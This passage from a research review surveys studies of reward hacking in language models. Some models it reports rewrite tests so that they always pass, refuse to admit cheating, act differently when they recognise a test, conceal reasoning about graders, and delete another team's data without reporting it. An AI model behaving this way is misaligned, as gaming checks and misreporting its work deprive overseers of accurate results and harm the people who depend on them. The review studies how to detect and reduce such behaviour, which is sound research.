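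The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct instead of breaking it. The same technique worked when there was no such association. After reading documents that described cheating models as favouring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, the model gave more consequentialist answers once it had learned to cheat. So a model may sincerely describe an exploit as harmless and still generalise badly from it.

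Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Emergent misalignment also appeared only inconsistently in that replication, so there was less for the method to prevent.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found almost no misalignment to prevent. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes, without telling them how to cheat. Both models learned to cheat, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but scored close to zero on the tests of sabotage and deception that MacDiarmid and colleagues used. The one exception was a test that Kimi had sometimes failed before this training too.

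Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation, telling a model in the strongest terms that cheating was evil. The model briefly cheated less, then resumed, but it still did not become misaligned. By the explanation above, this prompt should have made misalignment worse. The models are not immune, since both become misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents describing exploits in Anthropic's experiment may have primed its model to see cheating as part of a malicious character.

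A commenter on their work said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had also failed and gone unpublished. If so, cheating leads to worse misconduct less easily than the published results suggest.

Inoculation can also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction that had permitted misbehavior, even if the prompt meant the opposite. This happened less often when a model trained on its own answers, which is closer to how Anthropic uses inoculation in reinforcement learning. The experiments used supervised training, so the size of the problem in Anthropic's models is unknown.

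### Penalising a sign of shortcuts inside the model

Training could also penalise something more general than a particular trick. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) looked for a sign of shortcut-taking in a model's internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday subjects, such as customer surveys, that differed only in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. They used the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence as a direction along which to score any answer.

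They then trained two small models on coding problems and let them rewrite the tests. Both models began by tampering, but their rewritten tests were too demanding for their own code to pass. The models went back to trying to solve problems honestly for a while, rarely succeeded, and then returned to tampering, this time writing tests that always passed. One model never went back to tampering when the problems were easier. Limiting how many correct answers counted towards training made both models return to tampering sooner. A model that stops manipulating feedback may therefore start again when honest work becomes too difficult.

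During this training, the shortcut score rose along with the tampering, even though Wu and Tang had derived it from sentences that had nothing to do with code. Their most effective penalty changed the reward $r$ of an answer to

$$r'=r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)\quad\text{if } z>0$$

where $z$ measures how far the answer's shortcut score is above the average for its group, $\sigma(z)$ converts this to a number between 0.5 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

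An answer that passed the tests earned a reward of 3.5, and honest code that ran but failed them earned 0.5. For a tampering answer with $z=1$, the reward falls to 0.94 when $\alpha=1$, which is still more than an honest failure earns, and to −1.62 when $\alpha=2$. This probably explains why doubling $\alpha$ cut tampering in one model from 84.0% to 24.9%.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: tampering | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: tampering | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
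|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can rewrite tests, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Cannot rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The penalty performed better than a judge that read the answers, but locking the tests during training worked far better than either. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access would be simpler, and say they left the tests open so they could study tampering. One weakness is that the penalty applies only to answers with above-average shortcut scores, so even if every answer in a group involves tampering, those below the average keep their full reward.

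The direction comes from sentences about surveys and detects tampering with code, so it might also detect flattery or other manipulation of people, but Wu and Tang did not test this. Their result is encouraging for detecting exploits that the penalty's designers have not described, but it does not show that penalising small shortcuts prevents large ones.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties with inoculation prompting in a coding task and a medical conversation that partly rewards sycophancy. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole, and cheating did not increase significantly. Imperfect monitors and large differences between training runs remained problems.

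### Whether capable systems come to seek reward

These results bear on a dispute about motives rather than incentives. Turner warns against assuming that systems will come to value reward itself, and gives the example of a person who presses a button to reinforce an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the thoughts that led the AI to the bin, and those thoughts may be only about rubbish. If the AI never pressed the button itself during training, nothing has reinforced a desire to press it. An AI that came to understand the button might even avoid pressing it, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing at the expense of tidying up.

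The opposing argument is that a capable system trained on thousands of different tasks will learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, because this strategy helps with every task. Mistaken rewards would strengthen this strategy, just as they would strengthen Demski's reward hypothesis. The system could start to seek reward without having pressed any button, because it can apply what it knows about graders to new situations.

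Yudelson and Ivanov's results mostly support Turner. They concluded that their models had learned a set of exploits and a slight preference for using them, but no general drive for reward. In unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried one exploit and gave up, although a little more exploration would have earned them a higher score. They may have given up because of limited ability or too little training, and more capable models might search harder.

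Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence on the other side. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders rewarded a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. The researchers measured

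$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $f$ is the style, $G$ is what the grader wants, $D$ is what the other authority wants, and each rate is the share of answers in style $f$. If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour.

The gap grew during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model did not become similarly more responsive to users or to OpenAI's leadership. Late in training, its honesty also depended much more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty. In another test, it answered 4 when asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

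Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For GPT-OSS, the gap on one coding style was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. Kimi changed far less. These results are compatible with Yudelson and Ivanov's conclusion, because graders can strongly influence how a model writes code but have little influence on what it does elsewhere.

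The measurement does not show whether a model values approval in itself or follows the grader to protect some other goal. A large gap also does not mean that a model cheats, since a model that seeks reward may behave perfectly when the grader is accurate.

OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya found in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that o3 reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during the same kind of training, although it rarely succeeded in cheating. Later alignment training did not eliminate this reasoning. In an impossible coding task, the reasoning appeared in 62.1% of samples before that training and 58.3% of samples from the released model. In a task that tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to conceal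 it, and the researchers could not yet tell whether this model had acquired better motives or had stopped mentioning its thoughts about grading.

The two views imply different ways to deal with the incentive to manipulate. If Turner is right about a system, an exploit that training has never reinforced may do little harm, even if it would earn the highest reward. Developers should then focus on keeping the system from discovering exploits and on controlling what it learns from any it finds. Inoculation prompting fits this approach. Removing an incentive late in training might not undo the habits it had already produced.

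A reward-seeking system is more likely to exploit a gap in the feedback as soon as it recognises one, even if it has never used that gap before. Penalising flattery gives such a system no reason to leave the reward code alone because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes its graders reward. But the system should respond well to an arrangement that gives it nothing to gain from manipulation, as long as it believes the arrangement applies. Developers would have to close every gap it could recognise, and it might still behave differently when nobody was grading it.

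Judging whether training has worked is also harder with a reward-seeking system. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training o3 to read and reason about written principles against scheming before acting. Covert misconduct fell from 13% to 0.4% across varied tests, a much broader improvement than Beigi and colleagues achieved by training against a single exploit. But some serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautions that the model may have become better at recognising tests.

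### How often current models cheat

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

The same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

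By December, some models cheated very little on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

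Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a task as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The figures are therefore not rates of feedback manipulation. None of the scenarios Faisal describes involves slowly changing what a person wants.

The range does suggest that capable models need not cheat frequently. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, although the tracker does not show which of their training methods, if any, made the difference. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sums up the usual reason for concern about a high rate. A low rate is harder to interpret. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models cannot learn them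 in training, but a reward-seeking model could still get a low score by recognising that it was being tested.
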